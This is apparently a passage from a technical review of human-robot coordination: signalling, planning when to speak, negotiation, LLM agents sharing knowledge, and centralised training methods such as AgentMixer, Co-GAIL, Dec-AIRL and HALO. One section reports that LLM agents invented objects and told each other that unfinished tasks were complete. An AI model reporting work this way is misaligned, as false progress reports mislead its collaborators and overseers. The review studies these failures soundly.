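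A prior agreement lets the human and the robot coordinate with fewer messages. For example, they could agree to meet at L unless the human says otherwise, so the human needs to speak only when R is urgent. If sending a message reduces the reward by $c$, speaking in that case changes the reward from 4 to $10 - c$, which is worthwhile when $c < 6$. The average reward is then $10 - c/2$. However, if a message is lost, the robot will take the silence to mean that L is urgent.

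In the two-round game, the pair earns 15 under the silent plan. A late message that arrives between the rounds raises this to 17, the same as when the robot could see the first reward. An instant message would raise it to 20.

### Four kinds of message

Messages also differ in what they convey, and so in what the receiver has to do with them:

| What the sender conveys | In the two-device example | What the receiver must do |
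|---|---|---|
| An observation | "L is urgent" | Work out the best joint action |
| An intention | "I am going to L" | Choose the best reply |
| A command | "Go to L" | Comply |
| A signal through action | The sender sets off for L | Notice the move and interpret it correctly |

If the human is the sender and the robot responds as intended, all four earn 10, less any cost. The robot doesn't know which device is urgent, so announcing an intention or giving a command only lets it settle where to meet, which earns 7. This still helps a pair who never agreed on a meeting place. To earn 10, the robot would have to ask the human which device is urgent.

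### Signalling through action: speakers and listeners

Signalling through action needs no separate channel, but the partner has to guess the reason for each action. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with teams of two robots. In its main example, the robots carry a table across a room, and each can see only some of the obstacles. If one robot pushes the table sideways, it may have seen an obstacle, or it may be responding to an earlier push from its partner.

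The difficulty is that each robot's interpretation depends on the other's. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be what the two robots see, and let $\pi_1^*$ be the policy robot 1 would follow under central control, when it knows both. Leaving out the history, robot 1 comes closest to that policy with

$$\pi_1(a_1 \mid s_1, a_2) \propto \sum_{s_2} \pi_1^*(a_1 \mid s_1, s_2)\; \pi_2(a_2 \mid s_2, a_1)\; \Pr(s_2 \mid s_1)$$

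The middle factor is how likely robot 2 was to make its move if it saw $s_2$. Robot 1 needs robot 2's policy $\pi_2$ to calculate this, but $\pi_2$ comes from the same formula with the roles reversed. The calculation is therefore circular, because $\pi_2$ depends on $\pi_1$.

Losey and colleagues remove the circular dependence by giving the robots different roles. A *speaker* acts only on what it sees and ignores its partner's actions. A *listener* assumes that its partner is a speaker and infers from the partner's actions what the partner saw. The listener can calculate the speaker's policy because that policy no longer depends on the listener's.

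Their main theorem says that two robots that alternate between these roles can match a centralised team. The proof works as follows:

1. Robot 1 speaks. It takes an action $\bar{a}_1$ that reveals exactly what it sees.
2. Robot 2 listens. It now knows both observations, so it can calculate its best action under central control, $a_2^*$. It takes the action $2a_2^* - \bar{a}_2$, where $\bar{a}_2$ is the action it will take when its own turn to speak comes.
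3. They swap roles. Robot 2 speaks with $\bar{a}_2$, and its average over the two turns is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2a_2^* - \bar{a}_2 + \bar{a}_2) = a_2^*$. The same holds for robot 1.
4. As the turns become infinitely short, the team's motion approaches that of the centralised team.

This requires the strong condition that every possible observation has its own action, so that the listener can infer the observation from the action. A push on a flat surface has two dimensions, which is enough to convey the position of one obstacle of known size, but not enough to convey an unknown size as well. The two robots must also together observe the whole state, and time must be continuous. The two-round game has an action for each observation, but its rounds cannot be shortened, so the human's signal takes a whole round.

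Swapping roles is essential even when actions reveal everything. Losey and colleagues prove this with a system of two quantities that both grow if left alone. Robot 1 sees $s_1$ and robot 2 sees $s_2$:

$$\dot{s}_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad \dot{s}_2 = s_2 + a_1$$

The dots mean rates of change. Only robot 1's action appears here, because robot 2's action has no effect on the system. If robot 1 always speaks, it can respond only to $s_1$, with $a_1 = -K s_1$. The system's growth rates (its eigenvalues) are then $1 \pm \sqrt{-K}$. They add up to 2 for any $K$, so they cannot both be negative, and the system runs out of control. Robot 2 knows both $s_1$ and $s_2$ but cannot use them to control the system. If robot 1 also knew $s_2$, it could use $a_1 = -4s_1 - 4s_2$, which makes both growth rates −1 and brings the system to rest.

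In simulations, two robots carried a table past circular obstacles of known size in 1,000 random layouts. A centralised team always reached the goal. The others succeeded as follows:

| Roles | 2 obstacles | 4 obstacles | 8 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap at every step | 99.5% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Swap every 16 steps | 82.7% | 65.6% | 43.4% |
| One always speaks, the other always listens | 87.2% | 73.5% | 53.9% |
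| Both always speak | 75.7% | 54.5% | 30.5% |

Teams that swapped roles at every step did almost exactly as well as teams whose members sent each other the position of the nearest obstacle. Slow swapping was worse than fixed roles. When the sizes of the obstacles varied, explicit messages were always slightly better. In a test with two real robot arms placing a rod on a table, the pair that swapped roles every half second succeeded, while both kinds of fixed roles ended in a collision.

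None of these experiments included a person. A programmer can make two robots swap roles on a fixed schedule, but a person carrying a table will speak and listen whenever they like, and the robot would have to guess which one they are doing. People could still use one of the paper's results. If the best central policy includes some randomness, a speaker should act less randomly than that policy prescribes, because predictable actions are easier to interpret.

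### Deciding when to speak

Spoken messages are clearer than physical pushes, but they interrupt the listener. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah) treats speaking as one more action for the robot to plan. Its system, CommPlan, decides at every moment whether the robot should move, wait or speak.

The test setting is a mock kitchen where a person makes four sandwiches while a robot arm pours four cups of juice. The two must not work at the same spot at the same time. Both can see the whole state of the task, so the only thing hidden from the robot is where the person means to go next. The robot can inform the person of its next move, ask where they are going, or tell them where to make the next sandwich.

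CommPlan builds a POMDP in which the person's next destination is the hidden part of the state. The researchers learned how people move around the kitchen from 12 recorded sessions with three people, in which nobody communicated. They set the effects of messages by hand, because recordings with communication are hard to collect. In the model, for instance, a person obeys a command with a certain probability, but only while standing at the pantry, where the ingredients are. The person answers a question 90% of the time, and the robot receives a true answer 90% of the time.

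A message reduces the robot's planning reward by an amount that depends on the time $t$, in seconds, since the previous message:

$$\text{cost}(t) = 15^{\,1 - t/3} \quad \text{for } t \le 3, \text{ and } 1 \text{ afterwards}$$

The robot receives a penalty of 15 if it speaks again immediately, about 3.9 if it waits a second and a half, and 1 if it waits three seconds. It is also penalised if it announces a move and then does something else. The robot weighs these penalties against the time a message might save and the near-collisions it might prevent. In one session, it first asked the person to make the next sandwich at the second station, because it predicted that their paths would cross. Later it stayed silent when it could already predict with fair confidence where the person was going.

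Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. The shared reward fell with every moment the task took and with every collision:

| Robot | Shared reward | Time | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95 s | 0 |
| Speaks by hand-written rules | −312 | 99 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more than the silent robot or the robot with hand-written rules, although the differences in time were not significant and people did not rate the robots differently. The hand-written rules were sensible. They made the robot ask when it was unsure of the person's destination, announce each new activity, and give a command if it foresaw a clash. This robot sent only one message fewer than CommPlan, yet it did no better than the silent robot. Its messages may not have been the only reason, because it planned its movements as if it could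 not speak. The experiment therefore supports planning messages and movements together, but it does not show how much the timing of the messages contributed.

CommPlan occasionally repeated messages needlessly. Unhelkar and colleagues also found it difficult to set the communication costs once the robot had more messages to choose from.

### Commands, explanations and reminders

A robot can try to change a person's course of action by telling them what to do or by explaining its own actions. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared these options in the online table-carrying task from the earlier study of adaptability. It extended the model with a second hidden quantity, *compliance*, the probability that the person follows a spoken command.

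One study divided 151 people between three robots. The first could only push the table in its preferred direction, and 60% of people ended up turning the table that way. The second could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and 79% did so, which was not a significant improvement. The third could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and everyone adapted, although some people changed direction after a single disagreement and never heard the robot speak. Trust in the commanding robot was equivalent to trust in the silent one, but this did not hold for the robot that explained itself.

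Several people did not believe the explanation. One commented that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". The researchers tried a more confident version, "I know the best way of doing the task", with 52 more people. Of these, 90% adapted, again not a significant change, and trust did not improve.

Explanations may still work, since the robot never gave its actual reason, that it needed to see the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of automated driving, in which drivers preferred messages like "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them. Nobody could check whether the robot knew best, whereas a driver can look up and see whether there is an obstacle.

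Even a correct and welcome message can come in the wrong form. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) placed a robotic crash cart, a set of drawers with medical supplies, in a simulated emergency. Teams of three or four treated a dummy patient for five minutes at a time while the cart showed them where to find supplies and reminded them to give medication. It could do either task by speaking or by flashing lights on its drawers.

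In a pilot study, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish speaking. The researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. In the main study, 84 people each tried three arrangements. They reported the lowest workload, and found the cart most useful, when it used speech for finding supplies and lights for reminders. The opposite arrangement came second, and a cart that gave no help came last.

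These are people's impressions, and the study does not report whether the teams treated the patient faster or made fewer mistakes. A hidden operator controlled the cart and followed the team's conversation, so the results concern the form of the messages, not a robot's ability to choose them. Each arrangement changed both the search and the reminder signals, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

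### Negotiating who does what

Commands and reminders go one way, but MICoBot, a household robot built by Yu and colleagues, can also negotiate with the person. It decides whether to do a job itself or ask the person to do it, and either side can propose or refuse a division of labour.

A language model turns what the person says into constraints, such as "the robot fetches the scissors". The robot then searches for the way to divide the remaining steps that takes the least weighted effort. If it cannot satisfy all the constraints, it drops the most recent one and explains what it cannot do. It estimates the person's willingness to help from the tone of the conversation so far. In one trial, a person told the robot to open a package with scissors, which it could not do. The robot offered to bring the scissors if the person would do the cutting, and the person agreed.

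The 18 participants each worked with MICoBot and with a robot that left the allocation to a language model. They packed a gift box, assembled a toy car or poured a package into a bowl. MICoBot completed 78% of the tasks and the other robot 28%. Negotiation raised people's acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%, and of the other robot's requests from 70% to 75%.

Dialogue explains only part of MICoBot's advantage over the other robot. MICoBot had also learned in simulation which steps it could do and how long they took, whereas the other robot lacked this knowledge and kept attempting steps it could not do. People also helped MICoBot more, doing 40% of the steps with it and 18% with the other robot. Simulations isolate the effect of dialogue better. In them, a robot that could not start a conversation did especially badly because it could not ask for help. A robot whose partner could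 not start a conversation did only slightly worse than the full system.

MICoBot assumes that the human and the robot take turns and follow a fixed plan. One participant wanted the robot to lift the toy car for a moment so they could flatten the paper underneath. The robot replied with a request to close the lid.

### Sharing knowledge or predicting the partner

When PARTNR's designers compared centralised and decentralised control, the central planner had both more information and control of both agents. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, kept control decentralised and varied the information. A simulated human and a simulated robot, each run by its own copy of a language model, worked on 1,000 PARTNR tasks. The researchers switched three things on and off in every combination:

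- *Partner's state:* while in the same room, each agent sees what the other is doing, such as "picking up an apple".
- *Object knowledge:* on meeting in a room, the agents pool what they know about where objects are.
- *Prediction:* before choosing an action, each agent has to name its partner's next one.

The agents could not discuss plans or intentions. The table gives the success rate and the number of simulation steps without prediction:

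| What the agents share | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61%, 4,214 | 76%, 3,056 | 80%, 4,118 | 82%, 3,857 |
| Object knowledge | 54%, 4,914 | 77%, 3,041 | 80%, 3,081 | 82%, 2,951 |
| Partner's state | 59%, 4,022 | 76%, 3,425 | 81%, 3,193 | 84%, 3,112 |
| Both | 62%, 3,781 | 78%, 3,095 | 81%, 2,911 | 82%, 2,794 |

When the agents shared what they knew about objects, they needed up to 25% fewer steps, because they no longer searched for things their partner had already found. This sharing hardly changed the success rate of the three stronger models. Seeing the partner's state mainly reduced the proportion of unnecessary actions, which fell from 38% to 28% with DeepSeek, for example.

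The smallest model did worse with object knowledge alone. The exchange carried no penalty and was instant and always correct, so the problem must have been how the model used the information. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that objects kept appearing in new places in the model's list, and that it could not tell that its partner had moved them. Extra information may confuse a real planner, even though an ideal one can always ignore it.

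Predicting the partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The agents mentioned each other far more often in their reasoning, but they seem to have left jobs undone because they predicted that their partner would do them. The drop was smallest for DeepSeek when the agents shared the most information. These results are not evidence against human models in general, since AssistanceZero benefited from predicting its partner. It learned its predictions from play and considered many possible futures, whereas these agents had to commit to a single prediction, which was often wrong. Even with complete information about the house, the Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time.

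The robot did slightly more than half of the jobs but usually ran out of work before the simulated human, probably because only the human could clean, fill or switch on the things the robot had fetched. Sharing both kinds of information shortened the time the human spent working alone.

### Do the agents' pictures of the world come to agree?

The exchange of object knowledge in that study was automatic. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, instead let the two PARTNR agents write messages to each other in plain English. In one version, sending a message took up a turn in which the agent could have acted. In the other, messages were free. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the results were:

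| Communication | Success rate | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Each message uses up a turn | 53% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

A conflict occurs when both agents choose the same action on the same object. With Sonnet, exchanging messages almost eliminated conflicts, but the team completed fewer tasks. The two other models in the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, also succeeded less often when they had to use turns to send messages. Sending messages without using up turns did not help Sonnet, so the lost turns cannot explain why its team completed fewer tasks.

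To find the cause, the researchers measured how far the agents' pictures of the world agreed. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the sets of things that each agent has either seen or heard about from its partner. The agreement is the size of their overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|B_0 \cap B_1|}{|B_0 \cup B_1|}$$

Suppose each agent has seen five objects, three of which both have seen. The agreement is 3/7, or 0.43. If one agent describes its two other objects to its partner, the agreement rises to 5/7, or 0.71. If it instead describes two objects that do not exist, the agreement falls to 3/9, or 0.33.

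About two thirds of the references were to things that neither agent had seen. When messages used up turns, only 12% told the partner about something that only the sender had seen. With those messages, agreement ended 0.15 lower than it would have been from the agents' own observations alone. Without the references to things neither agent had seen, it would have been 0.19 higher.

The measure is somewhat harsh. It counts an invented object as a belief of the listener but not of the sender, so every invention lowers agreement, and some of the unseen objects were guesses about what the agents would find later. However, the logs do show real damage. Agents planned around objects that nobody had found and confirmed to each other that unfinished tasks were complete. When messages were free, they also kept repeating nearly identical status reports.

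Newer models can do much better, as the hospital tests of Teymoorianfard and colleagues showed.

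## Centralised methods as training aids for robots and people

A central planner needs both agents' observations while the task runs, which is hard to arrange with a real person. It is easier during training in a simulator, where software can read the whole state and everything both agents observe and do. A simulated human can also repeat a task millions of times. *Centralised training for decentralised execution* uses the simulator's extra information to train policies that each need only local observations to run.

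### How a central critic trains two separate policies

The method usually trains three neural networks: a policy for the simulated human, a policy for the robot, and a *critic* that estimates how well they act together.

1. The simulated human and the robot each receive their own observation, and each policy picks an action.
2. The simulator updates the state and pays the shared reward.
3. The critic, which receives the full state and both actions, scores the joint action. The score, called the *advantage*, is the return it expects after this joint action minus the average return it expects from that state.
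4. Each policy changes slightly. It becomes more likely to repeat its action if the score was positive and less likely if the score was negative.
5. The critic compares its predictions with the rewards that followed and corrects itself. The cycle then repeats.
6. At deployment, the engineers discard the critic and the simulated human. The robot keeps only its own policy.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, give the formula for step 4. With $w_i$ for the adjustable numbers in agent $i$'s policy, the direction of the change is

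$$\nabla_{w_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{w_i} \log \pi_{w_i}(a_i \mid o_i)\; \hat{A}(s, a)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_{w_i}$ means the direction in which a small change to $w_i$ increases a quantity fastest. The policy $\pi_{w_i}$ depends only on the agent's own observation $o_i$. The full state $s$ and the joint action $a$ appear only in the critic's score $\hat{A}$, so the policy still works after the critic is removed.

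Suppose both agents in the two-device example start by tossing a coin. Their average reward is (10 + 4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 3.5. If L is urgent, the critic scores a meeting at L as 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, a meeting at R as 0.5 and a split as −3.5. The human can tell which device is urgent and gradually learns to go there. Because the robot can't tell, the scores push it towards L in half of the games and towards R in the other half, and these pushes cancel out on average. Training therefore settles on the human going to the urgent device and the robot tossing a coin, which earns an average of 5.

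The outcome depends on the starting point. If the robot initially goes to L more than five times in seven, the human does better by meeting it there even when R is urgent, and the pair ends up earning 7. The critic's scores are correct in both cases, but this does not guarantee that training finds the best joint policy.

### The trap of copying a central policy

It may seem simpler to solve the central problem first and then train each agent to imitate its half of the solution. In the two-device example, the central policy sends both agents to the urgent device and earns 10. The human can copy this perfectly. The robot's training data, however, contain L half the time and R half the time after exactly the same uninformative observation. The closest imitation is the average of the central policy over all the states that the observation could mean:

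$$\pi_{\text{robot}}(a \mid o) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid o)\; \pi_{\text{central}}(a \mid s)$$

Here this gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for each device, so the robot picks a device at random. The copies earn 5, while the best separate plan, meeting at a fixed device, earns 7. More data or a larger network would not help, because the robot already imitates the central policy as closely as it can. The central planner never needed a fixed meeting place, so its behaviour contains no example of one.

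Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a physical version of the problem in *AgentMixer*. Two agents have to cross a bridge with two passages, each wide enough for two small agents or one big one. Their sizes change from round to round, and neither can see the other's. A central planner that knows both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. Agents that imitate the planner both head for the shorter passage and get stuck whenever one of them is big. They should always use different passages instead. Averaging the planner's actions can also produce an action it would never choose. If a planner goes left or right around holes in the middle of an ice sheet, an agent that cannot see the holes may copy the average of the two routes and walk into them.

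Copying is safe if the separate policies can reproduce the central policy exactly, as they could if the human told the robot which device was urgent. Li and colleagues prove that under this condition, imitating an optimal central policy produces optimal separate policies. They also tested imitation on a simulated four-legged robot whose legs had separate controllers, each with information only about its own part of the body. The policy with full information did very well in training, but its copies did badly when they had to control the robot without that information.

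### From central to separate control by degrees

*AgentMixer* avoids this problem by training the central policy and the separate policies at the same time. During training, a network with access to the full state adjusts the agents' choices, but the most likely joint action must still be the combination of each agent's own most likely action. For a continuous action, such as the force on a joint, the separate policies set the average and the central network sets only the amount of variation around it. The agents can therefore explore in a coordinated way without learning to rely on information they will not have after training.

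Li and colleagues compared *AgentMixer* with six other methods in six kinds of battle from the computer game StarCraft. Teams trained with AgentMixer won more often than all the others in four kinds of battle, tied with the best of the others in one, and won less often than the best of the others in one. Li and colleagues also prove that the method approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the best joint policy. For example, the human who goes to the urgent device and the robot that tosses a coin are in such an equilibrium, but their shared reward is 5 instead of the 7 they could get with the best joint policy.

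*CtoD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2026) starts with a fully centralised policy and shifts the agents to decentralised control in stages, with an extra module that adjusts the schedule. On StarCraft tasks, the resulting policies were competitive with those from standard methods and solved some coordination problems that those methods usually fail to solve.

Withdrawing information gradually gives the agents time to find another plan, but they still need a reason to adopt it. Suppose that in training the robot receives the human's observation in a fraction $q$ of the games, and that $q$ falls slowly from 1 to 0. Going to the urgent device earns 10 when the robot has the observation and 5 when it does not, so it averages $5 + 5q$. A fixed meeting place earns 7, which is better once $q$ drops below 0.4. If the robot always goes to L when it has no information, the human gains by going there too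 once $q$ is below 2/7, and the pair ends up earning 7. If the robot tosses a coin instead, the human never gains by changing, and the pair ends up earning 5.

### Co-GAIL: learning both roles from pairs of people

A simulated human has to behave enough like a person for the training to be useful. In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) recorded pairs of people working together in a simulator and trained a human policy and a robot policy on the recordings. A third network, the *discriminator*, replaced a hand-written reward. It learned to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the policies' behaviour, while the policies learned to make the two harder to distinguish.

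People may do the same task in several ways, and training of this kind tends to keep only the most common one. Co-GAIL therefore gives the policies a *strategy code*, a pair of numbers that stands for one way of doing the task. A recognition network estimates the code from the person's recent behaviour. To keep the codes meaningful, training also requires the network to recover the code from the simulated human's behaviour, and the simulated human to reproduce every recorded action, including the rare ones, from the estimated code. At deployment, the robot keeps its own policy and the recognition network, and a real person replaces the simulated human.

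Four people each tried every method 20 times on three simulated tasks: fetching treasure from two locked rooms, handing an object to the robot, and putting an object in a drawer. The table shows the average success rates.

| Training method | Treasure game | Handover | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot imitates recordings, with the human as part of the environment | 63% | 29% | 10% |
| Joint training without a strategy code | 53% | 33% | 29% |
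| Joint training with a code, but no reproduction of recorded actions | 64% | 59% | 41% |
| Co-GAIL | 89% | 73% | 61% |

Success with the training partner was a poor predictor of success with other people. In the handover task, joint training without a strategy code succeeded 99% of the time with its own simulated human but only 24% of the time with human recordings it had not trained on. Co-GAIL succeeded 81% of the time with its simulated human and 44% with the recordings. In all three tasks, Co-GAIL did better with the four real users than with the recordings, probably because people, unlike recordings, can adjust to the robot.

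The study was small and entirely in simulation, and the designers had to decide beforehand who would lead and who would follow. Co-GAIL's robot policy also needs the full state of the task as input, with only the person's strategy hidden. The method therefore trains two roles together but does not prepare the robot for missing observations.

### Dec-AIRL: learning to sort onions

*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) addresses this problem with a robot arm that sorts onions next to a person. Each picks an onion from a conveyor, inspects it, and either drops it in a bin or puts it back. They get in each other's way if both reach for the conveyor at once.

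The researchers recorded four pairs of people, each sorting ten batches of ten onions. A camera opposite each person recorded their hands and onion. Dec-AIRL then inferred a shared reward that would explain this behaviour, again using a discriminator, and trained policies to maximise it. A central critic received both workers' states, while each worker's policy received only its own: where its onion and hand were, whether the onion looked good or bad, and whether the other worker was reaching out too.

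The robot has access to the person's judgement of their own onion in training but not at work. If its policy depends on that judgement, it has to infer it from a camera on the wrong side of the onion. If the robot wrongly concludes that the person's onion is bad, it predicts that the person will use the bin, puts its own onion on the conveyor and meets the person's hand there. In a test with recorded data, the Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 such clashes. Co-GAIL and MA-AIRL, whose policies need the full state, led to 153 and 96.

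A simulated feeding task gave similar results. A robot arm brought a spoon to a person's mouth while the person leaned towards it. The researchers trained the other two methods on perfect information about both bodies, then added a small error to the person's position for the test. The table gives averages over 100 attempts.

| Policy | Steps | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
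| Expert that supplied the demonstrations | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

There is less evidence from the real robot arm. In five sessions of ten onions, the team with the Dec-AIRL robot left an average of one bad onion on the conveyor and the team with the MA-AIRL robot left two, while two people working together left none. Both robots' teams threw away two good onions per session. The human partners were members of the laboratory who followed a fixed routine, and the figures measure sorting accuracy, not how smoothly the human and robot worked together.

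### Teams whose members come and go

The person may not be needed for the whole task. *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extends Dec-AIRL to teams whose members change during a task. The model tracks who is on the team, and one of the available actions is to call in another member. The shared reward has to balance faster work against the use of someone's time.

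In a simulated fire with up to three firefighters, the flexible team took 12.4 steps on average, compared with 10.3 for a fixed team, because the flexible team called its members in one at a time. It still earned more reward (37.9 against 35.7), since the second and third firefighters were present for only 9.3 and 8.3 steps. In a simulated furniture task, the robot placed the parts of a table by itself but needed a person for the screws. The person was present for 13.2 steps instead of 16.3, and the reward rose from 1.7 to 4.1.

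Six people then built the table with a real robot arm, which called them through a message on a screen. Every attempt succeeded, and people were not needed for about the first 18% of the task time, before the robot first called them. The researchers did not run a comparison in which people were present from the start, and they encouraged participants to behave like the learned human policy, which was based on simulated demonstrations. The pilot therefore shows that the robot could call for help at a sensible moment, but not how well the system works with people who do not follow that policy.

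### HALO and the "rationality gap"

In HALO, Zhang and colleagues' method, two simulated humanoid robots learn to move objects together, with one standing in for the person. The method needs no recordings of people. The robots push an object through an opening, carry one through narrow passages, and turn corners with a long board.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such training is unstable because each agent updates its policy from its own point of view, as if its partner would stay the same. They stack the two agents' individual update directions into one long vector, $u_{\text{ind}}$, and compare it with $u_{\text{team}}$, the direction that increases the team's return fastest. They call the difference between the two the *rationality gap*:

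$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert u_{\text{ind}} - u_{\text{team}} \rVert^2$$

HALO corrects each update so that this gap shrinks. Let $h$ be the direction in which the gap grows fastest, and let $\sigma$ set how fast it should shrink. If the planned update $u_{\text{ind}}$ already shrinks the gap fast enough, HALO leaves it alone. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of $h$:

$$d = u_{\text{ind}} - \max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot u_{\text{ind}} + \sigma V}{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right) h$$

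The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, suppose $u_{\text{ind}} = (3, 1)$, $h = (1, 0)$, $V = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The fraction is (3 + 1) ÷ 1 = 4, so the corrected update is $(3, 1) - 4 \times (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$. The correction reverses the sign of the update's first component, which is an improvement only if the gap measures a real problem.

### Is there a gap when the reward is shared?

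If the agents share one return $J$ and calculate their directions exactly, the gap is zero. The human's individual direction is the slope of $J$ when only the human's policy changes, and the robot's is the slope when only the robot's policy changes. Stacked together, these slopes are the team's direction by definition:

$$u_{\text{ind}} = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_{\text{human}}},\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_{\text{robot}}}\right) = \nabla J = u_{\text{team}}$$

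Each agent can treat its partner as fixed when calculating its gradient, because a partial derivative holds the other variables constant. If their steps are small enough, the agents also cannot cycle, since each step increases the same $J$ until they reach a point where it is flat.

Large steps, however, can leave the team no better off. Suppose the robot in the two-device example always goes to L and the human always goes to R. Either would gain 7 on average by switching alone, but if both switch completely at the same time, they miss each other again and still earn nothing. The team's direction also moves both of them towards switching, so the problem is the size of the step, not a conflict between the individuals and the team.

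The gap in HALO must therefore come from approximation. Zhang and colleagues define each agent's direction using a substitute for the return, the critic's estimate with the partner's policy held fixed. This substitute has the right slope if the critic is exact and the training data come from the current policies. In practice, critics make errors, batches are small, and algorithms reuse data from slightly older policies and limit the size of each update. HALO also computes the two directions from separate loss functions, so any difference between these will also produce a gap. It is also unclear whether the agents share parameters, because the main text rules this out for agents with different bodies but the appendix describes the training method as "shared-parameter".

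On this reading, $V$ measures how far two estimates of the same direction disagree. Making them agree could still steady the training, but it would not show that the agents had overcome a conflict of interest. If sampling noise causes the disagreement, $V$ should shrink as it is measured with larger batches of data, without any correction. Nor does a $V$ of zero show that a policy is good. In the two-device example, $V$ is zero everywhere when the slopes are exact, including where the pair is stuck at 5.

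### What HALO achieved

In simulation, HALO had the highest average success rate over nine scenarios:

| Training method | Success rate | Measured gap $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 77.1% | 4.89 |
| HATRPO | 80.8% | 1.53 |
| PCGrad | 82.1% | 0.20 |
| HALO | 86.0% | 0.09 |

HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents one after another and limit the size of each change. PCGrad removes the parts of different updates that point in opposite directions. Methods with a smaller gap had higher success rates, but the differences in success were not proportional to the differences in the gap. Going from HAPPO to PCGrad removed nearly all of the gap and raised the success rate by 5 percentage points. Going from PCGrad to HALO reduced the gap by only another 0.11 but raised the success rate by almost 4 points.

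HALO also includes an adaptive schedule and a separate step that aligns the two directions, and these account for part of its advantage. In the hardest task with the long board, HAPPO succeeded 74.9% of the time, HAPPO with the projection alone 79.5%, and the full method 82.3%. Results varied by about 4 to 6 percentage points around these averages.

The researchers then put the policy on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, which carried objects with a real person while a motion-capture system tracked them. They compared it with PCGrad and with a robot that had trained alongside a moving load with random jolts instead of a learning partner. Each method had five trials per task:

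| Measure | Trained with a moving load | PCGrad | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to push an object through an opening | 74.2 s | 65.2 s | 61.7 s |
| Time to carry an object through a narrow passage | 101.6 s | 81.5 s | 76.2 s |
| Objects dropped in the narrow passage | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Long boards dropped when the person stopped unexpectedly | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The clearest difference is between robots trained with a simulated partner that learned and those trained with one that did not. Both robots trained with a learning partner had learned to wait when the person stopped. HALO's advantage over PCGrad was only a few seconds and could be due to chance, with five trials each. The trials therefore support training with a simulated partner that learns, whatever explains the rationality gap. How well such robots work with strangers is a separate question.

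### Cross-training: the human and the robot swap jobs

Training can teach the person as well as the robot. Some human teams use *cross-training*, in which members swap jobs to learn what their colleagues need and expect. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapts this for a person who places screws and a robot that drills them.

The robot plans with an MDP in which the person's behaviour is the only source of chance. Two parts of it are initially guesses: the probabilities of what the person will do next, and the reward for each of the robot's own actions. Training in a virtual environment improves both:

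1. *Forward phase.* The person and the robot do their own jobs. The robot counts what the person does in each situation and updates its probabilities.
2. *Rotation phase.* They swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws in the way it expects the person to. Whenever the person takes an action in the robot's role, the robot adds a fixed amount to the reward for that action in that situation.
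3. *Model update.* The robot computes a new policy from the new probabilities and rewards, and the cycle repeats.

The robot treats its initial guesses as imaginary observations. If it starts with one imaginary observation of the person choosing each of two screw positions, and then sees the person choose the left one four times, it estimates the probability of left as (1 + 4) ÷ (2 + 4) = 5/6. The person also learns, because the rotation phase shows them how the robot expects them to behave.

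The swap could also avoid the copying trap. If a person takes the robot's place in the two-device example and cannot see which device is urgent, they have to choose a meeting place, which the robot can copy, rather than demonstrate "go to the urgent device". This only works if the simulation hides what the robot will not know. That condition made no difference in the screw task because both partners could see everything.

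Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people. Before training, each described how they would like to do the job, for example with the robot drilling every screw as soon as it was in place. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a different policy. Half of the teams then cross-trained. In the other half, the robot learned from the person's ratings of each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. MIT News reports that every team then did the task with a real robot, with the person and the robot each keeping to their own role.

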